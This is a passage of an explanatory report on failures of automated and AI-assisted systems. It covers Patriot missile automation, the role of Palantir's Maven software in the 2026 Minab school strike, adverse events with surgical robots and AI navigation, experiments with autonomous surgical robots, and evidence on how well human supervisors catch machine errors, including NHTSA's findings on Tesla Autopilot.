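The main argument against requiring a person to approve every shot is that people may be too slow. If 30 missiles arrive within a minute and a crew needs ten seconds to decide on each, it can decide on only six in that time. Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts that a high level of automation is necessary against such an attack. Crews who trust the software too little could interfere with it and let missiles through. Scharre also acknowledges that autonomous weapons might react faster, or defend themselves when an enemy has jammed their communications.

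Restrictions imposed after the second Patriot shootdown allowed batteries to fire only when the Air Force specifically authorised it. Hawley says this extra check was often impractical in the time available against a ballistic missile. No more missiles came, so no one died because of the delay. Against a larger or better-equipped enemy, the same rule could have led to more deaths than the two shootdowns did.

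This argument is strongest when many missiles are arriving and few friendly aircraft are nearby, but in 2003 about one missile arrived every three days on average, while friendly aircraft flew more than 1,000 sorties a day. The Defense Science Board therefore recommended giving operators more control, although it accepted that heavy attacks would need a largely automatic procedure. It also expected future wars to be harder, because Patriot might have to deal with missiles and hostile aircraft at the same time.

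One compromise is to limit automatic fire to heavy attacks or to ballistic missiles, but the second limit would not have saved the F/A-18, because the batteries were in an automatic mode for ballistic missiles and the false track looked like one. Switching between modes also adds a risk, because everyone who gives orders must know which mode each battery is in. The tactical director in 2003 either did not know or forgot. Hawley criticised Patriot's automatic mode as nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence a decision without taking over completely. More such points would help only if crews had practised using them in simulated attacks where the software was sometimes wrong.

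## What part did AI play in the strike on the Minab school?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. People approved the target with support from the Maven Smart System, decision-support software made by the American company Palantir, so this was not an attack by an autonomous weapon.

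American intelligence still listed the Minab school as a military facility, although it had had about nine years to correct the record. On the evidence so far, AI did not create that error. Maven helped the old record pass through target preparation much faster than before, and some staff wrongly expected the software to catch out-of-date information.

### Where the information comes from

The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. It relies on officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who spoke anonymously and said they were limited in what they could share. Almost everything the public knows about Maven's part in the strike comes from these officials.

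The Pentagon began its investigation in March 2026, and officials say it has been all but complete for months. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times) reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to withhold the findings until after the elections. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). A draft House bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to a congressional committee within 30 days of completing it. But the Pentagon says the investigation is still under way, so even if the bill passes, the 30 days may not have begun.

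Commercial satellite images of the site are also public, but they don't show which analysts examined the site. A United Nations fact-finding mission published a report in September 2026 that explains the strike somewhat differently.

Even the number of deaths is uncertain. Bloomberg reported that at least 123 children died. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 students and 26 teachers. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) cites Iranian officials who put the number above 175.

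### How an old label became a target

The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), which summarises reporting by the New York Times, dates a barrier and a separate school entrance to 2016. Satellite images suggest that the school was fully separated from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

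In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that had no connection to the main military intelligence database, which supplies information for targeting. The observation was correct, but it did not reach the people who would need it. Similarly, at Cruise, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, but the paralegal writing to regulators did not.

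In a second-hand report, Zee News adds that analysts reviewed the building again in later years, but still nobody updated the main database. If that is correct, connecting the two systems might not have been enough, because somebody would still have had to act on the information.

Before the war, the Pentagon looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on the list of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, along with other possible targets, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

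Maven combines more than 150 sources of data into one picture for commanders. It comes after the initial intelligence work and before the final reviews in a targeting process that traditionally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets, which includes checking how each one serves the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they used Maven to do much of this work in several minutes.

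Faster preparation can make the later reviews worse if planners use it to propose many more targets. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. As an invented example, suppose 20 reviewers each have 50 hours before an attack, or 1,000 hours in total. They can spend ten hours on each of 100 targets, but only one hour on each of 1,000. If one record in 200 is badly out of date, the shorter list has about a 39% chance of containing at least one, while the longer list will contain five on average. With the longer list, reviewers therefore have more errors to find and less time to check each target. The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed the Minab target or how long they spent on it.

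Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why. People familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that users of such tools often come to expect things that are not in the contract.

Another possible check was a review by a Pentagon civilian-harm team, but no member of one reviewed the Minab site. The Pentagon built up these teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021. They map the civilian surroundings of a target, estimate who might be there and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Hegseth later cut their staff by about 90%, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. The officials blamed the lack of review on these cuts and on a decision to leave the team out of planning.

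Reviews of this kind had become routine but were not mandatory, and the officials do not know whether one would have revealed the mistake. Mapping the civilian surroundings seems a good way to find a school with a football pitch. But even the original team of ten would have had to examine about 100 targets each to review all of the first day's strikes.

### The UN's different explanation

According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the UN mission concluded that the United States had not adequately verified the intelligence it relied on, which suggested that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The anonymous officials' account centres on the old classification and does not mention a commander.

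Both explanations could be true, since a report of a commander there would seem more credible if the building was listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility. If a new report about a commander put the site on the list, though, how staff verified that report may have mattered more than how quickly Maven made the list.

Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also found that the school building was the intended point of impact. That fits the officials' account, because it means the missiles hit the target planners had set. A faulty missile would have been a simpler explanation that didn't involve Maven.

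The two accounts differ most on blame. The officials described a build-up of small decisions and missed opportunities. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and said the United States had acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings and accused the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, of bias. But in the same report the mission accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), so it is hard to dismiss the report as taking Iran's side.

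Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base. The UN experts found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes. Both statements could be true, because an active base could lie just beyond the school's walls. An accurate target record would have needed to show both the base and the school's civilian use.

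### Was the software at fault?

Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agree that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. Former officials also told O'Connor that AI-supported systems in the war had largely done what their programmers intended.

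No public evidence contradicts Palantir on this point. But neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published Maven's specification or its records of the Minab target, so outsiders have had little chance to find a fault.

Maven could still have contributed to the strike even if it worked exactly as specified, just as the Mars lander's engine software contributed to the lander's crash. Some staff at Central Command assumed that a target without a warning was backed by up-to-date intelligence. If Palantir's description of its duties is right, nobody had guaranteed that, so staff could not judge the age of the data from the lack of a warning. Some of them still seem to have found it reassuring.

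The strike involved a component error as well as an interaction accident. The targeting database still listed the school as a military facility nine years after the two were separated, which is an error by any reasonable specification. The system-level failure was that many later steps depended on the same record and none corrected it.

It is harder to say whether the strike would have happened without Maven. The record was wrong before anyone entered it into the software, and planners working by hand from the same database could have chosen the same building. American forces had made targeting mistakes long before Maven existed, including the 1991 bombing of a shelter in Iraq that killed more than 400 civilians. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such incidents often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI can speed up these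 errors if it simply copies existing military tasks.

A slower process would probably have produced a shorter list of targets for the first day, and the Minab site might not have been on it. Staff who did not expect the software to check the intelligence might also have looked at a recent image themselves. The order for an overwhelming attack created much of the time pressure, but Maven made it practical to prepare so many targets that quickly.

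The old record was therefore a more certain cause than the software. Correcting the record would very probably have prevented the strike, unless planners had decided to attack a known school because of the reported commander. Removing Maven would have made the strike less likely, but nobody can say by how much without knowing what the reviewers looked at and for how long.

Palantir's defence also leaves open whether the Pentagon should have asked for different software. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military mainly uses these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible. Lewis said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". Software can meet its specification and still lack such a feature. In Leveson's terms, the omission would be a system design error, and at least partly the customer's.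 Dividing up the causes this way can make it harder to hold anyone responsible, but it does not excuse the people who approved the target.

### The checks Palantir added

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, checking for facts that would disqualify it and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. One person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many they caught, how many they missed or how often they raised false alarms.

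The new functions show that Maven could do at least some of the checking that staff had expected of it, which weakens any suggestion that such software is unsuited to checking intelligence. They do not show that the earlier version was defective, since companies often add features that customers never ordered.

Whether data checks would have saved the school depends on what information they could use. If they compared only records already in Maven, they would have missed the analyst's 2019 note. Comparing those records with recent satellite images could have revealed the play markings. Even a warning that nobody had verified the site for several years might have prompted someone to look.

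The benefit also depends on whether reviewers keep checking the records themselves. Suppose a list contains ten badly outdated records and reviewers normally catch five. If new software catches eight, only two will remain even if the reviewers stop looking. If it catches four and the reviewers stop looking, six will remain, one more than before. Reviewers could plausibly stop looking because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is known as automation bias.

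Lewis argues that the military also needs to examine the effects of strikes involving AI, because otherwise it cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, but the military has been slow to learn from the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that the military had also delayed a separate review of the intelligence.

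### Did a language model help choose the school?

No public evidence shows that a language model selected, ranked or described the Minab site. The officials said that staff relied too much on the AI in Maven, but Bloomberg did not report which functions they meant. Maven grew out of a 2017 project that used machine learning to analyse drone video. It now does much more, and some of its functions, such as bringing many databases together on one screen, do not require machine learning.

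The most specific allegation comes from Iran. On 24 November 2026 its envoy, Gholamhossein Darzi, told the UN Security Council that American forces had used Maven and Claude, Anthropic's language model, on the day of the strike. According to Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026), Darzi said they had used these systems to analyse intelligence, prioritise targets and provide coordinates, and he cited published reports as confirmation. Iran is a party to the war, and its allegation concerns the day's operations as a whole, so it is not evidence that Claude handled the Minab target.

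Maven's records of the target could establish AI's role in the strike if they show which models processed the target and what staff saw as a result. A language model that summarised the old record without newer information would probably have repeated the mistake, but so would a rule-based program or a hurried human planner.

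## What goes wrong when robots and AI take part in surgery?

Surgeons work with machines in three main ways. Most surgical robots only reproduce the movements of a surgeon's hands. Navigation software shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient, and some of it now uses machine learning. A few robots, most of them experimental, carry out parts of an operation themselves. Surgeons still controlled operations in hospitals in September 2026, according to Nordqvist's *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (2026). A review, *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, classes most commercial systems as having no autonomy.

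### Robots that the surgeon controls

Hospitals and manufacturers send adverse event reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a device may have been involved in harm or a malfunction, but the reports do not establish the cause. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer, Leveson and colleagues, 2015) found 10,624 reports about surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, including reports of 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Robots and training have changed since then, but *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* still describes this as the most comprehensive data on the subject.

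| Malfunction | Reports | Injuries | Deaths | Share of reports in which the team switched technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken pieces fall into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | 2% |
| Instruments spark, or their tip covers burn | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | 2% |
| Instruments move, stop or switch on unexpectedly | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 9% |
| The system reports an error | 536 | 23 | 1 | 62% |
| The surgeon's picture blurs or disappears | 275 | 18 | 0 | 53% |

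Broken and sparking instruments accounted for most of the injuries listed here. System errors and video problems rarely injured anyone, but they led to 59% of all switches from the robot to hand-held instruments or open surgery. Switching technique is a safeguard that depends on people. A robot that shuts down when it detects a fault may leave instruments inside a patient, so shutting down is safe only if the team can remove them and continue without the robot. Alemzadeh and colleagues recommended simulators that train whole teams to handle technical problems.

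The surgical team and the set-up also appear among the reported causes. In a sample of injury reports, about 62% involved a malfunction, 7.1% an operator's error and 6.3% a badly positioned patient or badly placed incisions for the instruments. Bad positioning or placement resembles what Leveson calls an interaction accident, because the robot's arms can have too little room even when every part works correctly. These percentages are rough because manufacturers and distributors submitted about 98% of all the reports, and most reports of deaths gave little or no information about the cause.

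From 2007 onwards, the FDA received about 83 reports of injury or death per 100,000 robotic operations, or one in 1,200. This rate probably understates total harm, because many events go unreported, but it may overstate the harm that robots caused, because it includes complications that can happen in any operation. The rate of reported deaths was about nine times as high in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. Alemzadeh and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because these operations are more complex and the teams had less experience with robots. The robot was much the same in both groups, so its reliability is unlikely to explain the difference.

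Researchers later found many of the same problems in other machines. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, examined 521 reports on robotic hip replacements from 2017 to 2021. Of the 546 events they identified, 304 (56%) were hardware failures during the operation.

The share of reports that involve harm is harder to track over time. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* uses 4,568 reports from 2013 to 2023 on the da Vinci, the most widely used surgical robot, and classifies 46% of them as harmful. The figure for 2000 to 2013 was 14%. The later dataset must be a selection, because Alemzadeh and colleagues counted more than 5,000 reports in 2013 alone, so the increase does not show that robots became more dangerous. One example in the later dataset is a death after a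 surgeon misidentified the anatomy and cut an artery, which a perfectly working robot would not have prevented.

Hospitals' own records are more useful because they include the operations in which nothing went wrong. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* covers 295 operations with the Senhance robot. Staff recorded malfunctions in 3.4% of them, limited arm movement in 25.4% and collisions in 7.8%. Most of the limited movement and collisions came from one hospital, in Klaipeda, Lithuania. The hospitals used the same type of robot, so the difference probably comes from how teams positioned it, which patients they treated and how carefully they recorded problems.

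Performance figures can also leave out periods when the system failed. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) describes a test in which a surgeon used a new console to operate on a live pig for 32.5 minutes. For 3.7 of those minutes, the console received no updates from the robot's arms, and the team had to restart the software. The researchers reported the interruption but excluded it from their analysis of movement. That is reasonable for measuring how well the arms follow the surgeon's hands, but the resulting accuracy figures do not reflect the time when the surgeon could not operate.

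### From the scan to the surgeon's hand

Navigation software leaves the cutting to the surgeon but can contribute to an injury by showing an instrument in the wrong place. The error can begin at several points. Before sinus surgery, a scanner makes a three-dimensional image of the patient's head. In the operating room, the system matches that image to the patient's head, often using points touched or scanned on the face, in a step called registration. A tracker then follows a sensor on the instrument, and the software draws the instrument's tip on the scan. The surgeon uses this drawing and the picture from a camera in the nose to decide how far to push.

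Suppose a manufacturer allows registration to be off by 2 degrees and tracking by 1 millimetre. If the image is rotated by 2 degrees around the bridge of the nose, a surgeon who tests the system by touching that spot will find no error. But 80 millimetres further in, the same rotation shifts the image by 2.8 millimetres, and a 1-millimetre tracking error in the same direction brings the total to 3.8 millimetres. The screen may then show the instrument's tip 3 millimetres from a wall of bone when the tip is already pressing against it, even though registration and tracking have both met their specifications and the surgeon has correctly followed the screen. In the deepest sinus, the carotid artery, which supplies the brain, runs behind such a wall.

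Some hospitals check for these errors separately. *Robotic-Assisted Spinal Instrumentation from C1 to S1* reports that British spine surgeons checked 48 operations for inaccurate registration and for system drift during surgery, and found neither. This is encouraging, but the true rate of each could still be as high as about 6%.

### The TruDi reports

In 2021 the medical device company Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to its TruDi Navigation System for sinus surgery. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation that appeared in Tuoi Tre News, compared FDA reports on the device from before and after the change. The FDA had received seven malfunction reports and one injury report during the device's first three years or so on the market, when it had no AI. Since the change, it has received at least 100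 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events, which describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025.

Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and in another case a surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, and both have sued in Texas. A lawyer for one of them told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery".

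One lawsuit also alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology, and that the surgeon in both stroke cases, a paid Acclarent consultant, had warned the company of unresolved problems. Reuters could not verify these claims. Even if the 80% figure is correct, it means little unless we know what the software had to get right and how large an error counted as a miss.

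Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed TruDi. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" connecting the navigation system or its AI to any injury. In its view, the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

It is also unclear whether the AI helped locate instruments. According to Acclarent, the software uses machine learning to identify parts of the anatomy and to calculate a short, valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. If it mislabelled an artery, it could suggest a dangerous path while still showing the instrument in the right place. An error in the instrument's displayed position more naturally suggests a problem with registration or tracking, which navigation systems had long before machine learning. But Acclarent also advertised real-time feedback during operations,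 so the public description does not rule out a larger role for the AI.

Reports rose from fewer than 3 a year to about 25, but nobody has published how many operations used TruDi in each period, so the risk per operation may or may not have risen. Suppose surgeons used it in 4,000 operations before the change and 50,000 afterwards. The 8 reports before and the 100 after would then both amount to 2 per 1,000 operations, and the risk would not have changed. If they used it in only 8,000 operations afterwards, the rate would have risen to 12.5 per 1,000.

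Even a higher rate would not show that AI was responsible, because reporting habits change too. Alemzadeh and colleagues found that reports of broken instruments rose suddenly after mid-2012, when the manufacturer changed its reporting practices. The FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident, and publicity or a lawsuit can prompt more. The injuries are not specific to AI either. *Complications Associated with Microdebriders in Otolaryngology Procedures from 2011 to 2021*, a study of powered cutting tools, found reports of navigation malfunctions, cerebrospinal fluid leaks and arterial injuries.

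These objections weaken the case against the AI but don't rule out that it was at fault. A twelvefold increase in the total is a good reason to investigate, and a lack of evidence is unsurprising when the relevant records are confidential. The most useful data would be the number of operations with each software version, which Integra may be able to estimate, and TruDi's logs from the operations that went wrong. Those logs might show whether an error began in registration, in tracking or in the software that labels anatomy.

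### Recalls of AI devices

Recalls are somewhat stronger evidence than adverse event reports, because a manufacturer or regulator has concluded that something needs correcting. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Most of these devices have nothing to do with surgery. Sixty of the 950 (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, and 43% of those recalls came within a year of authorisation. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, with 109 recalls.

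Lee and colleagues say that the share of recalls that came early was about twice as high for AI devices as for all devices authorised by the same route. Part of the difference may come from timing. They collected their data in November 2024, when a device the FDA authorised in 2023 could not yet have had a late recall. Because so many AI devices on the list were new, early recalls would make up a large share even if AI devices were no more likely to fail early.

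After adjustment for company type, medical specialty and period of authorisation, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for AI devices with no reported clinical validation as for those with it. Most AI devices reach the American market because their makers show that they are similar to a device already on sale, which may not use AI. Showing this usually requires no trial on patients. Relying on the earlier device has the same weakness as Boeing's use of a military tanker's record to support a different airliner.

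How people use a device also matters. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls*, a study of 903 AI devices, estimates that devices with reports of incorrect use had about three times the recall risk of those without, although the uncertainty range includes no difference. A recall may follow from a confusing screen or inadequate training as well as from an inaccurate algorithm. The study also associates missing clinical evidence with recalls.

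### A robot that clips and cuts

The best-known example of a robot performing surgical steps itself comes from Johns Hopkins University. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that performed part of a gallbladder removal on eight gallbladders from dead pigs, none of which it had seen in training. It succeeded on all eight without a person correcting it.

The robot was a da Vinci controlled by two machine-learning models instead of a surgeon. Every three seconds, one model, the planner, used recent camera images to produce an instruction in words, such as to place the second clip on the left tube. The other model turned this instruction into about two seconds of movement. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that both models were trained on about 17 hours of recordings from 34 other gallbladders. The task had 17 steps, in which the robot held the gallbladder, clipped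 the duct and artery attached to it, and cut between the clips. People loaded the clips and changed the tools.

To prepare the robot for its own mistakes, the researchers put it in bad positions, such as just after a missed grasp, and recorded how a person corrected them, according to the *SRT-H* (2025) project page. They also refined the planner with a version of DAgger, the method that had kept a simulated kart on its track. ZME Science reports that the robot corrected itself about six times per operation in the tests. In one case, the clip applier was about to close on both tubes, and the planner redirected it to one.

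These corrections made the robot reliable even though its parts were fairly inaccurate. The planner chose the right next step 97% of the time and the right corrective movement only 70% of the time. In five minutes it would make 100 decisions. If a single wrong choice of step ruined the operation, and the errors were independent, the robot would finish only about 5% of operations. It finished all eight because it could detect a bad result and issue a better instruction a few seconds later. Testing the planner alone would have greatly underestimated the robot's performance.

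Eight successes leave the true success rate uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 100%. The robot was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon, although it moved more smoothly. For that comparison, the researchers altered its instruments to mimic clipping and cutting without doing either, so that the surgeon could work on the same tissue afterwards.

### What dead tissue leaves out

A gallbladder on a bench does not bleed or move with breathing, and the camera lens is less likely to fog up. The robot still performed well when the researchers used red dye as a substitute for blood, but dye changes only how the tissue looks. If a clip slips off a living artery, blood keeps flowing and can cover the camera. This would be a common-cause failure, since the planner, the supervising surgeon and the model that moves the arms all rely on that camera. SRT-H also had cameras on its wrists,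 but they are too bulky for the small incisions of keyhole surgery.

A patient's breathing can cause problems even when a person controls the robot. In *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026), a surgeon used humanoid robots to operate on two live pigs. The pigs' breathing and a slight drift of the robots' bases kept moving the points where the instruments entered the body. Breathing could also interfere with tracking blood during surgery. *Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control* (2026) describes a robot that clears blood and seals the injury, which the researchers tested on a spleen outside the body with fluid pumped through it. They note that an earlier method of tracking blood assumed that only fluid and instruments move, which would not be true in a breathing patient.

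Because the tissue was dead, SRT-H could also pause safely for a new clip, whereas a patient with a half-cut artery cannot wait. Surgeons can override the robot by voice or touchscreen, but nobody had to intervene in the eight tests, so the tests don't show how quickly a surgeon could take over in an emergency. The surgeon might have to quickly understand what the robot had just done, stop the bleeding and perhaps switch to open surgery.

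### Living animals and the first patients

Trials in living animals have begun to fill these gaps. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot on 849 recordings of surgeons removing the appendix from live rabbits. It then operated on four other rabbits. A surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and pressed keys to tell the robot which phase of the operation it was in. The robot completed three of the four operations, including the cut with an electrically heated instrument, in 15 to 34 seconds each.

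The fourth attempt failed because of how the surgeon and the robot exchanged control. The surgeon handed over control with the robot's left arm in an awkward position, and a safety limit on the joints stopped the arm, as intended, before the learned software could act. The surgeon finished by hand, and all four rabbits were healthy a week later.

The surgeon had to supply the phase because the software meant to recognise it worked poorly with the new camera, matching the surgeon's phase only 24.6% of the time. In earlier simulations, the robot reached the tissue and closed its jaws on it in 81% of runs when it received the correct phase, but in 25% when it relied on a phase recogniser trained on recorded video. The same software moved the arms in both cases.

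Yee and colleagues also found the same mismatch between open-loop and closed-loop results as driving research. They started with a general-purpose vision model and retrained zero to four of its layers on surgical recordings. Each version ran 16 simulated operations. A run counted as a violation if an instrument strayed more than 10 millimetres from its entry point.

| Layers retrained | Average error on recorded operations | Simulated runs with a violation |
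|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.152 | 6% |
| 1 | 0.148 | 19% |
| 2 | 0.146 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.143 | 56% |
| 4 | 0.142 | 69% |

The more closely a version matched the recordings, the less safely it operated, so the version with the lowest error was the most dangerous. Yee and colleagues instead used the simulations to choose a version, and in the live rabbits the robot never strayed more than 0.84 millimetres. Every deviation of more than 5 millimetres that day happened while a person was controlling the arms. The robot's result is good, but it covers only about a minute of autonomous surgery.

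Other teams report similar progress. In December 2025 the Chinese company MicroPort MedBot had its Toumai robot remove a live pig's gallbladder. The robot completed 88% of the steps at the first attempt and adjusted itself to finish the rest, according to Quast's *No Hands on Deck*. China Daily (2026) reported that a robot from the Chinese Academy of Sciences made injections inside the eyes of living animals with a 100% success rate. Injecting an eye is extremely delicate, but it takes much less time than removing an organ, so there are fewer chances for one error to lead to another.

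In patients, autonomy has advanced furthest in surgery on bone, which keeps its shape better than soft tissue. MedTech Dive reports that Monogram Technologies completed what it called the first fully autonomous knee replacement with a robotic saw, at a hospital in Ahmedabad, India. It was part of a trial that will cover 102 operations, with three months of follow-up. Such a robot still depends on registration, the step that locates the bone. If registration is off by a few millimetres, a surgeon holding the saw might notice that the bone does not match the screen, but a robot will cut in the wrong place unless it has another way to detect the error.

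## Do human supervisors catch the machine's errors?

People who supervise machines usually have one of two tasks. Some watch a machine that acts by itself and step in if it fails, like a surgeon overseeing a robot that cuts bone or the driver of a car that steers itself. Others approve or reject what a machine recommends, like an officer with a list of proposed targets. Watching is hard because failures are rare and often come without warning. People who approve recommendations often have little time and little information that did not come from the machine, which makes their task hard too.

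### The ironies of automation

The classic account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a psychologist's paper mainly about chemical plants and similar industries. Designers there automated what they could because they considered operators unreliable. They left operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which usually included dealing with failures.

Automation makes the operator's remaining work harder. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may have lost the skill to run the process by hand. Operators usually take over after something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. They also need to know what the process is currently doing, and someone who has to act within seconds has no time to find out. In manually run plants, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before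 their shift to get a feel for the process.

Bainbridge also cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Her final irony is that the most successful automation may require the most operator training, because its operators get the least practice.

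She calls the supervisor's job impossible when a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, since a person then cannot reliably judge which of its decisions are wrong. That is true of some tasks, but a driver can see a lorry across the road without understanding the car's software.

Recent evidence from endoscopy supports her point about fading skills. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to help doctors find polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain part of the drop.

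### Taking back control of a car

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take over from an automated car at 70 mph, with no emergency and no time limit. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, during which a car at that speed travels about 60 to 800 metres. People would probably react faster to an obvious danger, but the range shows that an average is a poor guide to the slowest drivers.

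Drivers can have both hands on the wheel without being in full control. In another simulator study, *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off. They did better when it switched off at regular intervals than when it switched off because they had looked away from the road.

In both studies, the system alerted drivers when they had to take over. But with Level 2 automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver constantly supervises, the driver often has to notice a failure without any warning.

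### What NHTSA found about Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, keeps a car in its lane and at a set speed or distance from the car ahead. NHTSA began investigating it in August 2021 after a series of collisions with stopped emergency vehicles, and reviewed 956 crashes before closing the investigation in April 2024. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), about half were irrelevant or had too little data. The other 467 included 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Thirteen of those crashes were fatal.

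NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard was visible before impact in the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could determine this. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 where it was visible for at least ten, and for less than two seconds in only 8. Among 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

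These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for paying attention. At the time, the cars mainly checked for a hand on the steering wheel, but a driver can keep a hand there without watching the road. NHTSA also found that Autopilot resisted manual steering and switched off its lane-keeping when drivers persisted, which could discourage them from taking part in the driving. Other manufacturers' systems let the driver steer and then resumed lane-keeping.

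That design contributed to another 111 crashes, in which drivers seem to have switched off the steering function by accident while the cruise control stayed on. NHTSA studied 55 of these, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering. The driver thought the car was still steering when it was not, which could happen without any component failing.

NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a "weak driver engagement system" with automation that drivers could use with few restrictions. The crash data support this conclusion, but they cannot show how often drivers catch Autopilot's errors, because when a driver brakes in time there is usually no crash to investigate. The data also do not give a reliable crash rate, because Tesla received data mainly from crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of police-reported crashes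 in the United States.

Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023, although it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes the remedy as a software update that made visual alerts more prominent, simplified the controls, added checks, and suspended the steering function for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. About 99% of the cars had the update by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

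In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall update worked, after identifying 20 relevant crashes in cars that already had it. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports that owners had to opt in to part of the update and could easily reverse that part, which weakens the update as a safeguard against inattentive drivers.

### Tesla's supervised driving software

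Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a separate Tesla product that also handles city streets, junctions and traffic lights. It is still Level 2, so the driver must watch the road at all times. NHTSA has two main investigations into it under way.

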